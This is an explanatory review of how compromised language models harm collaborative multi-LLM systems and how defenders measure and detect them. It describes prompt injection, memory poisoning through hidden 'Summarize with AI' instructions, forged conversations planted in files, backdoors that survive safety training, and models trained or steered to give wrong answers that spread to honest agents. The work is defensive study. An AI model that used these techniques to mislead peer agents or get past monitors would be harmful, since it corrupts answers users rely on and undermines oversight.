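# Detecting malicious language models in collaborative multi-LLM systems

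## How language models work together and how one of them can do harm

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. A collaborative system combines or exchanges the outputs of two or more language models, often from different suppliers, to produce one result. Researchers often call this a multi-agent system and its members agents, particularly when each has its own role, memory and tools. One commercial example is the Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which GPT drafts a report and Claude reviews it before the user receives it.

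Builders combine language models to get better answers. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 methods of collaboration in one software library and compares them. Collaboration beat the individual models in 61.0% of the combinations of models and data, by up to 25.8% for the best methods, and brought no gain in the rest. A pool of eight different models did better than one model repeated eight times. Builders therefore have a reason to include models that other people trained, even though they cannot vouch for how those models behave.

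### Four levels of collaboration

*When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding et al., 2025) sorts methods for combining language models by how much access they need to each model. That level of access determines how much of the answer a malicious model can influence and what evidence it leaves.

At the API level (the interface through which a program sends a model a question and receives a reply), a router picks one model for each question. It might send a legal question to a model that did well on legal texts and a programming question to another. The chosen model writes the entire answer, so if it is malicious, no other model's output reduces the harm.

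At the text level, models read one another's output. Microsoft's draft and review is a simple example. In a debate, each model answers alone, then reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually for a few rounds. Most research on collaboration is at this level, probably because, as Feng and colleagues suggest, exchanging text works with closed commercial models, takes little engineering and leaves the intermediate outputs open to inspection. However, it also allows one model's errors to pass into the next model's input.

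Logit-level methods have the models choose each token jointly. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token, which are then converted into probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The notice period in days is". Three honest models each give "90" a probability of 0.8 and "30" a probability of 0.2, while a malicious fourth gives them 0.05 and 0.95. Averaging the probabilities gives about 0.61 for "90" and 0.39 for "30", so "90" wins. If the honest models instead gave "90" only 0.6 and "30" 0.4, the averages would be about 0.46 and 0.54, and the false answer would win. Averaging protects the answer only when the honest models are confident enough, which here means giving "90" a probability above 0.65. The models must also share a vocabulary of tokens.

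At the weight level, the builder merges the models' parameters, the numbers set during training. If a parameter is 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in another, a plain average makes it 0.3 in the merged model. The models usually need the same architecture. After the merge, only one model answers and there are no messages between members to examine, so any check on a member has to happen before or during the merge. One method, greedy soup, checks models by adding them one at a time and keeping each only if the merged model's score on a development set improves. *Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage at all four levels and found the logit and weight levels more robust than the other two, but the technical requirements of these two levels limit where builders can use them.

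### The interaction graph

At the text level, a defender can draw the system as an interaction graph, with a node for each member and a directed edge from each sender to each of its receivers. The pattern of edges is the topology.

Suppose a company asks four members how many days' notice it must give to leave a supply contract. The right answer is 90. Members A, B and C are honest, and D is compromised. The topology is a two-way chain in which A exchanges messages with B, B with C, and C with D. In round one, D answers 30 and cites an amendment that does not exist. C receives this along with B's correct answer, then also answers 30 in round two.

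| Member | Receives from | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 90 | 90 |
| B | A and C | 90 | 90 |
| C | B and D | 90 | 30 |
| D | C | 30 | 30 |

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, use a notation that carries over to most graph-based defenses. Let $M_{ij} = 1$ if member $i$ receives messages from member $j$, and 0 otherwise. Let $Q$ be the question and $R_i^{(t)}$ the reply of member $i$ in round $t$. Then

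$$R_i^{(t)} = \mathrm{LLM}_i\left(Q, \{R_j^{(t-1)} : M_{ij} = 1\}\right).$$

In round one, the members answer from the question alone. In each later round, a member's reply depends on the question and on what its neighbors wrote one round earlier. In the example, $M_{CD} = 1$, $R_C^{(1)}$ is 90 and $R_C^{(2)}$ is 30.

After the last round, $T$, an aggregation step turns the replies into one answer, $R = \mathrm{Agg}(R_1^{(T)}, \ldots, R_N^{(T)})$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, list the usual choices: a majority vote, a summary by another agent, or the output of whichever member speaks last. The choice changes the outcome. A vote gives 90 after round one and a tie after round two. If the system takes the last output and D speaks last, the company gets the false answer after either round.

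In some systems, members reply in turn rather than simultaneously. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, each member reads what its neighbors have already written in the same round. A false answer can then travel from D through C to B within a single round, so a defender cannot determine from the number of rounds alone how far it may have spread.

### How a member becomes compromised

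Wang and colleagues describe a member as a base model with a role, a memory and a set of tools. An attacker can compromise a member through any of these parts.

Prompt injection is an attack made through the text that a model receives. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes two forms. In direct injection, the attacker is the system's user and adds instructions that override those of the application's designer. In indirect injection, the attacker changes a web page or document that the system will later read, and so needs no access to the conversation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running in the August 2026 risk list of OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Recorded incidents were still relatively few.

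Poisoning a member's memory has a longer-lasting effect. Microsoft (2026) found numerous real attempts to do this through links that fill in a prompt for an AI assistant. In its illustrative example, a finance chief clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post, which gives the assistant a hidden instruction to remember one cloud provider as the best. Weeks later, the assistant recommends that provider. A defender who reads only the later conversation may find no trace of the attack.

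Members can use tools such as search engines and document parsers, and an attacker who manipulates a tool can change what a member reads or does. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives an exploit of GitHub's connector for AI agents as an example of a poisoned component. It also lists forged messages between agents. These are awkward for a defender because an attacker who alters a message on its way from B to C has compromised the channel between them but neither member. Removing B would exclude an honest member without identifying the compromised channel.

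Malicious behavior can also come from training. To build test cases, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned some models (trained them further) on wrong and unsafe answers. They trained others by reinforcement learning with the reward reversed, so bad responses scored higher. Outside the laboratory, an attacker can plant examples in public data that a developer will collect, or publish a malicious model for others to build on.

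Some of these models carry a backdoor, a hidden trigger such as a word or phrase that switches on the bad behavior. Testing may miss the backdoor if it never includes the trigger. Further training does not reliably remove it. NIST cites research in which backdoors persisted after users fine-tuned the model and after additional safety training.

### Compromised, infected or just wrong

In round two, C and D give the same false answer, but no attacker controls C. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls a member infected if the attacker does not control it, its initial reply passed a check for the attack's success, and its reply in a later round fails that check. C meets all three conditions. An honest member that answered 30 from the start would meet only two, and would count as mistaken.

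The definition covers any change from right to wrong, whatever the cause. An honest member can also make an error through its own reasoning, so a defender who wants to call C infected still needs evidence that C received the false claim before repeating it. Part of that evidence is that C and D are neighbors in the graph.

A defense must deal with infected members as well as attackers. Zhou and colleagues let attackers act for one round, then compared defenses by the attack success rate after three rounds, which is the share of members giving wrong or harmful outputs. The rate was 11% higher in a memory attack and 30% higher in a tool attack when the defense dealt only with the attackers than when it also dealt with infected members. In the example, if a defender cuts off D after round two, C still sends "30" to B.

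The literature does not use "malicious" consistently. Yang and colleagues reserve it for models that someone has engineered to give wrong, misleading or unsafe responses. *BRA-Audit* (2026) applies it to any agent that introduces corrupted information, even when the cause is a hallucination or a tool error. A detector built on the broader definition may help catch errors, but its alarms are weaker evidence of an attacker.

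### Why one message is not enough

Many existing safeguards, including LlamaGuard and WildGuard, check the input and output of one model at a time. Such a filter would find little to flag in D's message, "The contract requires 30 days' notice," because it is polite, relevant and free of dangerous content. A filter with its own copy of the contract could catch the error, but it would then be answering the question itself. C's message is even harder to catch because C shows no sign of tampering.

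Contradictions between messages are easier to find. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a model made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not observe, relying on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, and a simple rule could exclude a scout once two others had contradicted it. Nobody told the model that a source might be unreliable. As the rate of lying increased, Claude Mythos 5 kept its accuracy on route choices near 0.85, while the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Models can compare reports, but a builder cannot assume that every model in a system will do so unprompted.

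An agent that disagrees with the rest of its group may be honest. Anthropic also tested groups of four agents in which the shared evidence favored the wrong option and individual members held the decisive facts. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts scored near 100%. A defense that silenced every dissenter would make this problem worse.

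Small effects can also add up. Shi and colleagues attacked a tool used by one member of a group of six and compared the members' internal states with those in a clean run. No member's state deviated by more than 3.00%, but the combined state of the system deviated by 51.78%. This was a single pilot, and the 51.78% figure depends on how the researchers combined the states. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a separate threshold for each member will be enough.

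### Comparing messages with numbers

To compare messages automatically, a detector first turns each one into a text embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The standard comparison is cosine similarity, which for two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses two. The honest reply "90 days" is (4, 3), D's reply is (3, 4) and an off-topic remark about the weather is (−3, 4). The honest reply has a similarity of 0 with the weather remark and 24/25 = 0.96 with D's reply. The same difficulty arises with real embeddings, because two sentences that differ in a single figure are close in subject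 and wording, and cosine similarity does not measure truth.

A graph neural network adds information about who talks to whom. In each layer of the network, every node receives its neighbors' vectors and combines them with its own, a step known as message passing. A bare version takes half of the node's own vector and half of its neighbors' average:

$$h_i' = \tfrac{1}{2}h_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mean}\{h_j : M_{ij}=1\}.$$

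After the replies of round one, A, B and C are at (4, 3) and D is at (3, 4). In the first layer, C's neighbors, B and D, average (3.5, 3.5), so C moves to (3.75, 3.25). D moves to (3.5, 3.5), while A and B stay where they were. C's vector now partly reflects D's reply, although C has not yet repeated anything false. A second layer moves B to about (3.94, 3.06), and A would move only in a third. Each layer spreads D's influence one edge further, which is why Shi and colleagues can use a layer as a rough stand-in for one round of conversation.

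Plain averaging also makes the culprit harder to tell apart from the honest members, because one layer halves the distance between A and D. The network of Wang and colleagues instead learns how to combine a node's vector with those of its neighbors, and it takes in an embedding of what each neighbor sent. How such a network learns to produce a suspicion score depends on whether labeled examples of attacks are available.

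The company with the contract first measures how often the joint answer is wrong with D in the system and how often without it. It then records the messages as a graph and scores each member for suspicion. Next it adjudicates, deciding whether D is compromised and C infected, or whether either has made a mistake. It isolates D and corrects C only after that decision. It can isolate D by cutting its edges, masking its output or replacing it. Because the detector may miss D, the company also needs to protect the aggregation step separately. Finally, it tests the whole defense against attackers who try to get around it.

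## Measuring the damage before adding a defence

The company with the supply contract cannot tell what a defense is worth until it knows how well its system works without an attacker and how much it loses with one. Yang and colleagues express the loss as a difference between two runs. Let $\mathcal{M}_+$ be the honest models, $\mathcal{M}_-$ the malicious ones and $\mathcal{C}$ the method that combines them. The damage is

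$$\mathrm{score}\left(\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{M}_+)\right) - \mathrm{score}\left(\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{M}_+ \cup \mathcal{M}_-)\right).$$

### Running the baseline

Suppose the company writes 200 contract questions with known answers. A, B and C together answer 160 correctly, or 80%. With D added, the system answers 130 correctly, or 65%. The damage is 15 percentage points, or about 19% of the original score. Researchers report both kinds of figure and don't always make clear which one they mean.

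The totals don't show how many individual answers changed. Suppose 40 right answers became wrong after D joined and 10 wrong answers became right, a net loss of 30. Both runs used the same questions, so the company can estimate the uncertainty from the 50 answers that changed. The standard error of the net loss is roughly $\sqrt{50}$, or 7 questions. Two standard errors either way gives a loss of 16 to 44 questions, or 8 to 22 points. The company should also run the honest system twice, because language models do not always answer the same way. If 12 right answers become wrong between two honest runs, D probably did not cause all 40 of the losses.

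Adding D also increases the number of members, which can itself change the score. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) controlled for this by comparing a pool of eight models, a pool of the best six, and those six plus two adversarially trained models. A router chose one of the two malicious models for 82–93% of queries, although they made up a quarter of the pool. For two methods that combine text from several models, scores differed from those of the six-model pool by no more than noise. The company can set up a similar control by running A, B and C with an honest fourth member.

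It also needs the score of its best member working alone. If B alone answers 70% correctly, collaboration adds 10 points when everyone is honest, and the system with D does worse than B alone. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) likewise separates the gains from honest debate from the loss caused by replacing a member with a malicious one.

These scores describe the joint answer. To measure how far a false claim spreads among the honest members, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, first run the system without an attacker and keep only the questions that every honest member gets right in the last round. Call this set $Q^+$ and the set of honest members $\mathcal{H}$. If $r_{i,q,t}$ is member $i$'s answer to question $q$ in round $t$, and $y_q$ is the right answer, then

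$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|\,|Q^+|}\sum_{q \in Q^+}\ \sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}:\ r_{i,q,0}=y_q} \mathbf{1}\left[r_{i,q,T} \neq y_q\right].$$

The sum counts the cases in which an honest member starts with the right answer and ends with a wrong one. This definition leaves out the attacker's own answers and the questions that the honest system gets wrong. With three honest members and 100 remaining questions, 45 cases give an attack success rate of 45/300 = 0.15.

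### One malicious model among six

Yang and colleagues ran the comparison across all four levels of collaboration. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, and fine-tuned five copies on different kinds of data, including Python, math and instruction following. They then added a sixth, malicious model, which they made in four ways. Two were the fine-tuning on bad answers and the reversed-reward training described earlier. The third was a prompt telling the model to be deceitful and to answer wrongly from time to time. The fourth was activation steering, which changes the model's internal state as it runs:

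$$h = h^+ + \alpha v,$$

where $h^+$ is the normal activation, $v$ is a direction associated with hallucination and $\alpha$ sets the strength, here 5.

The experiments tested two collaboration methods at each level on ten datasets, two each for safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction following. At the logit and weight levels, they used only the two trained models.

Scores fell most for the routers. The largest drop, averaged over the ten datasets, was 34.99% for a router built on a graph neural network and 21.72% for one built on a language model, compared with 7.08% for feedback, in which models comment on one another's answers, and 4.79% for debate. Simple averages of the published scores give somewhat different figures, such as 33% for the graph router and 19% for the LLM router, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

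The damage also depended heavily on the task. The table gives scores for the five honest models alone and with the model trained on reversed rewards added. CocoNot tests whether a model declines requests it should not fulfill, GSM8k contains math word problems, and HumanEval contains programming problems.

| Method | CocoNot | GSM8k | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM router | 0.568 → 0.368 | 0.576 → 0.459 | 0.893 → 0.836 |
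| Graph router | 0.613 → 0.184 | 0.738 → 0.728 | 0.643 → 0.364 |
| Debate | 0.298 → 0.242 | 0.653 → 0.726 | 0.871 → 0.779 |
| Feedback | 0.296 → 0.254 | 0.667 → 0.663 | 0.643 → 0.664 |
| Logit averaging | 0.499 → 0.454 | 0.596 → 0.613 | 0.829 → 0.850 |
| Logit contrast | 0.519 → 0.556 | 0.565 → 0.220 | 0.850 → 0.793 |
| Greedy soup | 0.444 → 0.430 | 0.535 → 0.535 | 0.729 → 0.729 |
| DARE TIES merge | 0.549 → 0.529 | 0.495 → 0.523 | 0.814 → 0.836 |

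Logit averaging showed no drop on average. Yang and colleagues attribute this to each model's small weight in the average, which was one third in their setup. Greedy soup held up because these malicious models mostly failed its development-set test, but a more careful attacker could build one that passes. In *RogueMerge* (2026), merged models that contained a malicious contribution often scored higher than clean ones, so a good score is not evidence of a clean merge.

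The other two deep methods were less robust. Logit contrast pushes the best model's token scores away from the worst model's, so a malicious model in either role affects every token. The method's GSM8k score fell by more than half. DARE TIES merges a thinned-out version of each model's changes. Its score on NLGraph, a test of reasoning about graphs, fell from 0.518 to 0.145.

### How malicious the test models were

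Yang and colleagues also tested each malicious model alone. The steered model scored below 0.03 on eight of the ten datasets, including zero on GSM8k and HumanEval, so it was more broken than subtly harmful. The graph router's 34.99% drop therefore mostly measures how often the router relies on a model that can hardly answer anything. A simple check of each member's competence might have caught the steered model.

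The prompted model lowered the average by only 3.24% in the routers and 3.65% at the text level. But when run alone, it beat the unmodified model on five of the ten datasets, so the weak effect is poor evidence that systems resist prompted attackers. It does suggest that a builder who tests only with a prompted attacker will underestimate the danger.

The damage also depends on the strength of the attack. In one of two systems that the researchers steered at different strengths, the CocoNot score stayed between 0.36 and 0.49 at strengths from 1 to 4.5, then fell to 0.17 at 5. A baseline measured at only one strength could have been taken before or after that drop.

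Adding a malicious model raised the score in about 40% of the 240 comparisons. Some of these gains amount to only a few answers. For example, adding the prompted model raised the LLM router's HumanEval score from 0.893 to 0.907, which is two more correct programs out of 140. Other gains are much larger. With the reversed-reward model in the pool, the feedback system's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, rose from 0.220 to 0.402. That model alone scored 0.608 on IFEval, slightly above the unmodified model, so it was still competent at this task.

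The graph router's result is harder to explain. Its score on SafetyBench, a 1,000-question multiple-choice test, rose from 0.515 to 0.777, although the malicious model alone scored only 0.377. Adding that model to the pool probably led the router to choose different honest models. If so, an honest sixth model might have had a similar effect, but the experiment had no such control. An improvement this large is also a reason to be careful when interpreting drops of the same size.

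Yang and colleagues then increased the number of malicious models for the graph router and debate. With five in the pool, performance fell by 88.0% on CocoNot, 58.9% on GSM8k and 51.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. When they kept the pool size fixed and varied the mix of malicious behaviors, malicious models did more harm if they all behaved the same way. In a debate, this is possibly because models that make the same error reinforce each other, while models that make different errors argue for competing answers. The result also depends on which behavior the models share, since a pool of steered models would do badly for reasons that have little to do with uniformity.

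The findings partly held for a pool of five models from different families. On GSM8k, the malicious model lowered the score in five of eight settings. The exceptions included debate with the reversed-reward model, where the score rose from 0.737 to 0.789. On its own, that model was slightly better at GSM8k than the unmodified one.

### How topology changes the spread

At the text level, the damage also depends on which agents read each other's messages. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) arranged six GPT-4o-mini agents in five topologies. One agent argued for wrong answers while the other five revised their own answers over ten rounds. The table gives the five honest agents' percentage accuracy in the first and last rounds.

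| Topology | Facts | Common sense | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5 → 84.2 | 64.9 → 65.4 | 86.6 → 83.7 |
| Ring | 93.9 → 78.2 | 63.9 → 61.4 | 87.1 → 83.9 |
| Binary tree | 93.9 → 75.0 | 63.2 → 57.5 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
| Star | 95.0 → 66.8 | 64.1 → 53.5 | 86.7 → 84.8 |
| Complete graph | 94.1 → 80.4 | 63.6 → 58.3 | 87.1 → 85.8 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected systems are more vulnerable, but their results support this only loosely. The complete graph has every possible edge, yet it came second on facts and first on math. The math results also differ by at most three points, or about three of the 113 questions.

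Their star may not be a plain star either. They report its efficiency, the average of 1/distance over all pairs of agents, as 0.833. A hub with five outer agents connected only to the hub would have an efficiency of 0.667, while 0.833 fits a hub whose outer agents also form a ring. The 66.8% may therefore not apply to an ordinary star.

The measured damage depends on the baseline here too. The complete graph's accuracy on math fell 1.2 points from round one, but the damage was about 3.5 points relative to the 89.4% it reached with no attacker. The attacker both spread errors and prevented the improvement that honest discussion would have brought.

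A builder cannot reliably skip the experiment and judge the risk from the three graph measures that Yu and colleagues tested. They ranked the topologies by each measure and compared these rankings with the experimental results, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The best measure, the share of shortest paths exposed to the attacker, had an average correlation of only 0.367, and efficiency had one of 0.067.

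The damage also depends on what the attacker sends. When the attacker promoted stereotypes, the honest agents still recognized them almost every time. In a test with GPT-3.5, a single honest agent among five that produced harmful text had an average toxicity score of 0.097, against 0.920 for the attackers. Factual errors spread much more easily, probably because safety training teaches models to reject hateful or dangerous text but cannot teach them every fact.

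*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared structures then in use by putting one faulty agent into each of six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers made the agent faulty by either rewriting its profile or inserting errors into its messages. Performance fell by an average of 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where a higher agent hears from others that also talk among themselves. It fell by 10.5% in flat systems, where all communication is two-way, and by 23.7% in linear systems. The researchers attribute the smaller loss in hierarchical systems to the higher agent, which sees several versions of an answer before deciding.

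The comparison does not isolate the effect of topology, because there were only two systems of each kind and they also differed in their roles and number of agents. One linear system and one flat system ran only on programming, the task with the largest average loss (22.6%, compared with 9.9% for math and 4.7% for translation). The paper's conclusion also gives different figures for the hierarchical drop, 12.1% and 9.2%.

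Huang and colleagues found that inserted errors sometimes raised the score, by up to 12.1% in one debate system. In one example, an obvious mistake led another agent to ask for a correction, and the reply also fixed an older bug. A gain after an attack can therefore be real, but it doesn't justify keeping the malicious agent. Subtle errors did more damage than obvious ones, and a faulty agent did more damage when it gave instructions than when it followed them.

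Later work does not support a fixed ranking of structures. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) injected communication faults into different systems. Switching to a flat structure recovered 19.3–27.0% of the failures, while changing the language model recovered only 0.2–4.5%. These were faults in delivering and handling messages, not lies. Still, a builder who chose a hierarchy because of the 2024 results might do worse on this kind of failure.

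The danger of a compromised hub is more consistent across studies. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that false claims spread least in rings and most in networks with a few heavily connected hubs. Abedini and colleagues placed an attacker at different positions in groups of six agents, using six newer models including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The attack success rate was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub of a star, 0.33 in a complete graph and 0.24 at a leaf of the star.

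Their explanation uses a model of opinion from social science. After enough rounds, each honest member settles at

$$b_i = (1-\psi)s_i + \psi\sum_j w_{ij}b_j,$$

where $s_i$ is its initial belief, $w_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that it gives to neighbor $j$, and $\psi$ is its openness to others. Let 1 stand for the attacker's claim and 0 for the honest members' initial belief, and set $\psi$ to 0.5 with equal attention to all neighbors. If the attacker is the hub, the five honest members hear from nobody else and settle at 0.5. The average over all six is (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6, or 0.58. In a complete graph, each honest member gives the attacker a fifth of its attention and settles at 1/6, for an average of 0.31. If the attacker is a leaf, the hub settles at 0.125 and the other leaves at 0.0625, for an average of 0.23. These averages are not success rates, but they put the positions in the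 same order as the experiment.

*MADBench* (2026) found much less persuasion. At most 3.26% of honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one during debate, and stronger models were less affected. The difference may come from the setup, since Abedini and colleagues used prompts to vary how agreeable the honest agents were. In *MADBench*, a compromised orchestrator, the component that hands out tasks and produces the final answer, still easily diverted the system, so the company can receive a wrong answer even when every honest agent keeps the right one.

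Whether the attacker is outside or inside the system also matters. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studied a malicious user who asks honest agents for harmful work. With GPT-4o, the system completed 31% of harmful browser tasks in a star and 16% in a chain. On harmful programming tasks, however, it completed 17.5% in a star and 42.5% in a chain. With GPT-5.4, it completed at most 3% of the browser tasks in any role arrangement tested. No topology was safest in every setting, and a stronger model sometimes made more difference than a new topology.

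### What a baseline report must contain

A second team should be able to repeat the baseline and see where the damage arose. It needs to know the message budget as well as the topology because, as *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out, changing the topology also changes how many messages the members exchange unless the experimenter fixes the number. The paper also tracks one claim, chosen in advance, and records which members receive, use, pass on or correct it. The company could do the same with the false "30 days." Its report might look like this example, which uses invented results.

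| Entry | Contract system |
|---|---|
| Members | Model and version, role, tools and memory of A, B, C and D |
| Collaboration | Two-way chain, three rounds, 12 new messages per question after the initial answers, majority vote |
| Attack | D's prompt argues for a wrong notice period; tested at three strengths |
| Members alone | A 66%, B 70%, C 68%, D 21% |
| Joint score | 80% with A, B and C; 81% with an honest fourth member; 65% with D |
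| Uncertainty | Five runs of each system on the same 200 questions, with the spread between runs |
| Changed answers | 40 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, listed by question |
| Results by task | Notice periods, payment terms and liability, with the number of questions in each |
| Spread | Honest members' answers in every round, and who received, repeated or corrected "30 days" |
| Position | The same attack with the compromised member at each place in the chain, and a separate test of the vote-counting component |
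| Cost | Tokens, time and money per question |

The company should keep the raw messages as well as the scores, because a detector will need the messages. It should also repeat the baseline when a supplier updates a model, because a defence tuned to the earlier models may target a problem that the updated ones no longer have.

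## Recording the interaction and training a detector on labelled attacks

In the baseline, the company knew that D was compromised because it had planted D. In ordinary use, it has to infer from what the members wrote and did whether any are compromised. A supervised detector learns to do this from earlier conversations in which someone has labelled the attackers, and it can use only what the company recorded.

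### What to log

Each record should hold at least the sender, the receiver, the round, the text and any tool calls that led to the message. Three records from the contract example might look like this.

| Round | Sender | Receiver | Text | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | "90 days" | Searched the contract and received the notice clause |
| 1 | D | C | "30 days, under the amendment" | None |
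| 2 | C | B | "30 days" | None |

The log should take each sender's name from the software that delivers the messages, never from the text. In *SentinelAgent*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs agents that read files, browse the web and run code. One file the system opened appears to have contained a forged conversation in which the user approved running a script. A logging program that identified speakers from the text would have recorded an approval the user never gave.

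OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, defines fields for these records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* represents each agent invocation or tool call as a span, which is one timed step. The fields include the agent's ID and version, the conversation's ID, the model the program requested and the model that replied. Comparing the last two can reveal that a supplier has substituted one model for another. The conventions are still in development, and the text of messages is an optional field. A company that accepts the defaults may therefore record that D wrote to C, but not the words "30 days."

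Without the text of an interaction, a detector loses most of its evidence. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors to separate normal sessions from attacked ones, where each session was a single agent calling tools. The detectors were measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked session above a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A graph neural network reached 0.640 using the tools' names, the length of their responses and a numerical fingerprint of their inputs. It reached 0.917 with embeddings of the tools' input and output text. Most of these attacks changed what a tool received or returned but didn't change the pattern of calls.

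When members come from different suppliers, their records may also be stored in different places. In the five-agent system of *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026), each agent kept its own log, so tracing one request meant joining the logs of every agent it reached. Passing a shared trace identifier along with each request would make this easier. Some suppliers will not reveal their prompts or the model's reasoning. *TraceAegis* (2025) works without them, using only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which an operator can record at the gateway the calls pass through.

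The company should also record which member supplied each value in a tool call. Suppose D gives C the number "30", and C enters it into a calendar tool that schedules the notice to the supplier. An ordinary tool log would show C as the source. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracing values across agents for this reason. It also warns against logging some agents only during high-risk operations to save storage, because an attacker can disguise harmful work as low-risk requests and route it through those agents.

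A compromised member must not be able to edit the evidence against it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found that the descriptions of the monitoring systems did not report signatures or other protection against later changes. The company can reduce the risk by recording messages on the channel between members and storing them where no member can write.

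### Utterance graphs and execution graphs

The company can build two kinds of graph from these records. An utterance graph is an interaction graph whose edges carry the text of the messages. An execution graph adds the tools as nodes and the tool calls as edges, so a path in it can run from an incoming document through several members to an action.

| Question | Utterance graph | Execution graph |
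|---|---|---|
| Who sent "30 days" to C, and when? | Yes | Yes |
| Did a tool return the amendment that D cites? | No | Yes, if the log includes tool outputs |
| Did D call a tool outside its permissions? | No | Yes, given a list of permissions |
| Did C change its answer because of D? | No | No |
| Is 30 days wrong? | No | No |

The second question helps separate two explanations for D's answer that look the same in the utterance graph. If D's search tool returned a forged amendment, the tool or its data may be compromised. If no tool returned one, D probably made the amendment up or got it from its prompt or memory.

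SentinelAgent (He et al.) uses an execution graph, starting with a static graph of the interactions that the system's design allows and then building a dynamic graph of those that take place. A monitor checks the nodes for problems such as an agent using a tool outside its role, and the edges for messages that carry injected instructions. It also compares whole paths with a library of known attack paths, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks acceptable.

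The monitor collects events through OpenTelemetry and Phoenix, an open-source tracing platform. It applies fixed rules to permissions and uses safety models to assess the text. When a path matches the library but no node or edge looks abnormal, the monitor repeats the checks with a stricter setting. If it still finds nothing, it passes the case to a person.

One of the paper's two case studies shows why a message's path alone is not enough to detect an attack. An email assistant had one agent to classify messages, one to summarize them and one to reply. In one attack, an incoming email asked the assistant to forward a malicious link to someone else. The message went from the classifier to the replying agent and then to the email-sending tool. Automatic replies normally take the same route, so the evidence of an attack was in the text and the recipient's address.

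SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both case studies, but He and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate or a detection rate over a larger set of attacks. They also assume that the monitor itself is not compromised, which is a strong assumption because the monitor relies on language models and reads the same hostile text as the agents. Experts also need to review the rules and attack paths. SentinelAgent is therefore best treated as a design for recording and inspecting a system, and its accuracy still needs to be measured.

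Neither graph shows why C changed its answer. The log contains the messages C received from both B and D. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes links that the software records directly from links inferred afterward, and puts influence in the second group. To test whether D's message influenced C, the company can rerun C's second round several times without that message. C's own explanation is weaker evidence, because a model can cite a message it did not use or leave out one it did.

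Inferred links can also appear more useful than they are. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, used six collections of agent runs to test whether links between a step and the earlier steps it may have relied on help predict failure. On SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks, a model given only the size of each run had an AUROC of 0.663. Adding the inferred links raised it to 0.804, but adding fake links instead, which joined each step to the one before it, raised it to 0.827.

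Zhao also made fake graphs by redirecting each step's links to different earlier steps while keeping the number of links the same. After correction for multiple tests, the real links did not perform clearly better than the fake ones in any of the six collections. The result covers one simple model with four summary measures, and it concerns failures in general, not attacks. The company can still run the same check by shuffling the links, retraining the detector and seeing whether its score falls.

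### How G-Safeguard scores a member

G-Safeguard (Wang et al., 2025) applies a graph neural network to the utterance graph. It treats detection as node classification, giving each member a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be an attacker.

It starts with the member's own history. A text embedding model $\mathcal{T}$ turns everything that member $i$ has written up to round $t$ into one list of numbers:

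$$x_i^{(t)} = \mathcal{T}\left(R_i^{(1)}, \ldots, R_i^{(t)}\right).$$

Each edge gets a list of its own. If $R_{j\to i}^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th message that member $j$ has sent to member $i$, and there have been $K$ such messages, then

$$e_{j\to i}^{(t)} = \mathcal{F}\left(\mathcal{T}(R_{j\to i}^{(1)}), \ldots, \mathcal{T}(R_{j\to i}^{(K)})\right).$$

The function $\mathcal{F}$ learns how to combine the messages. It accepts any number of them, so it can be used in systems where members do not write to each other every round. It loses information because it ignores their order. A member that sent "90" and then "30" gets the same edge features as one that sent "30" and then corrected it to "90."

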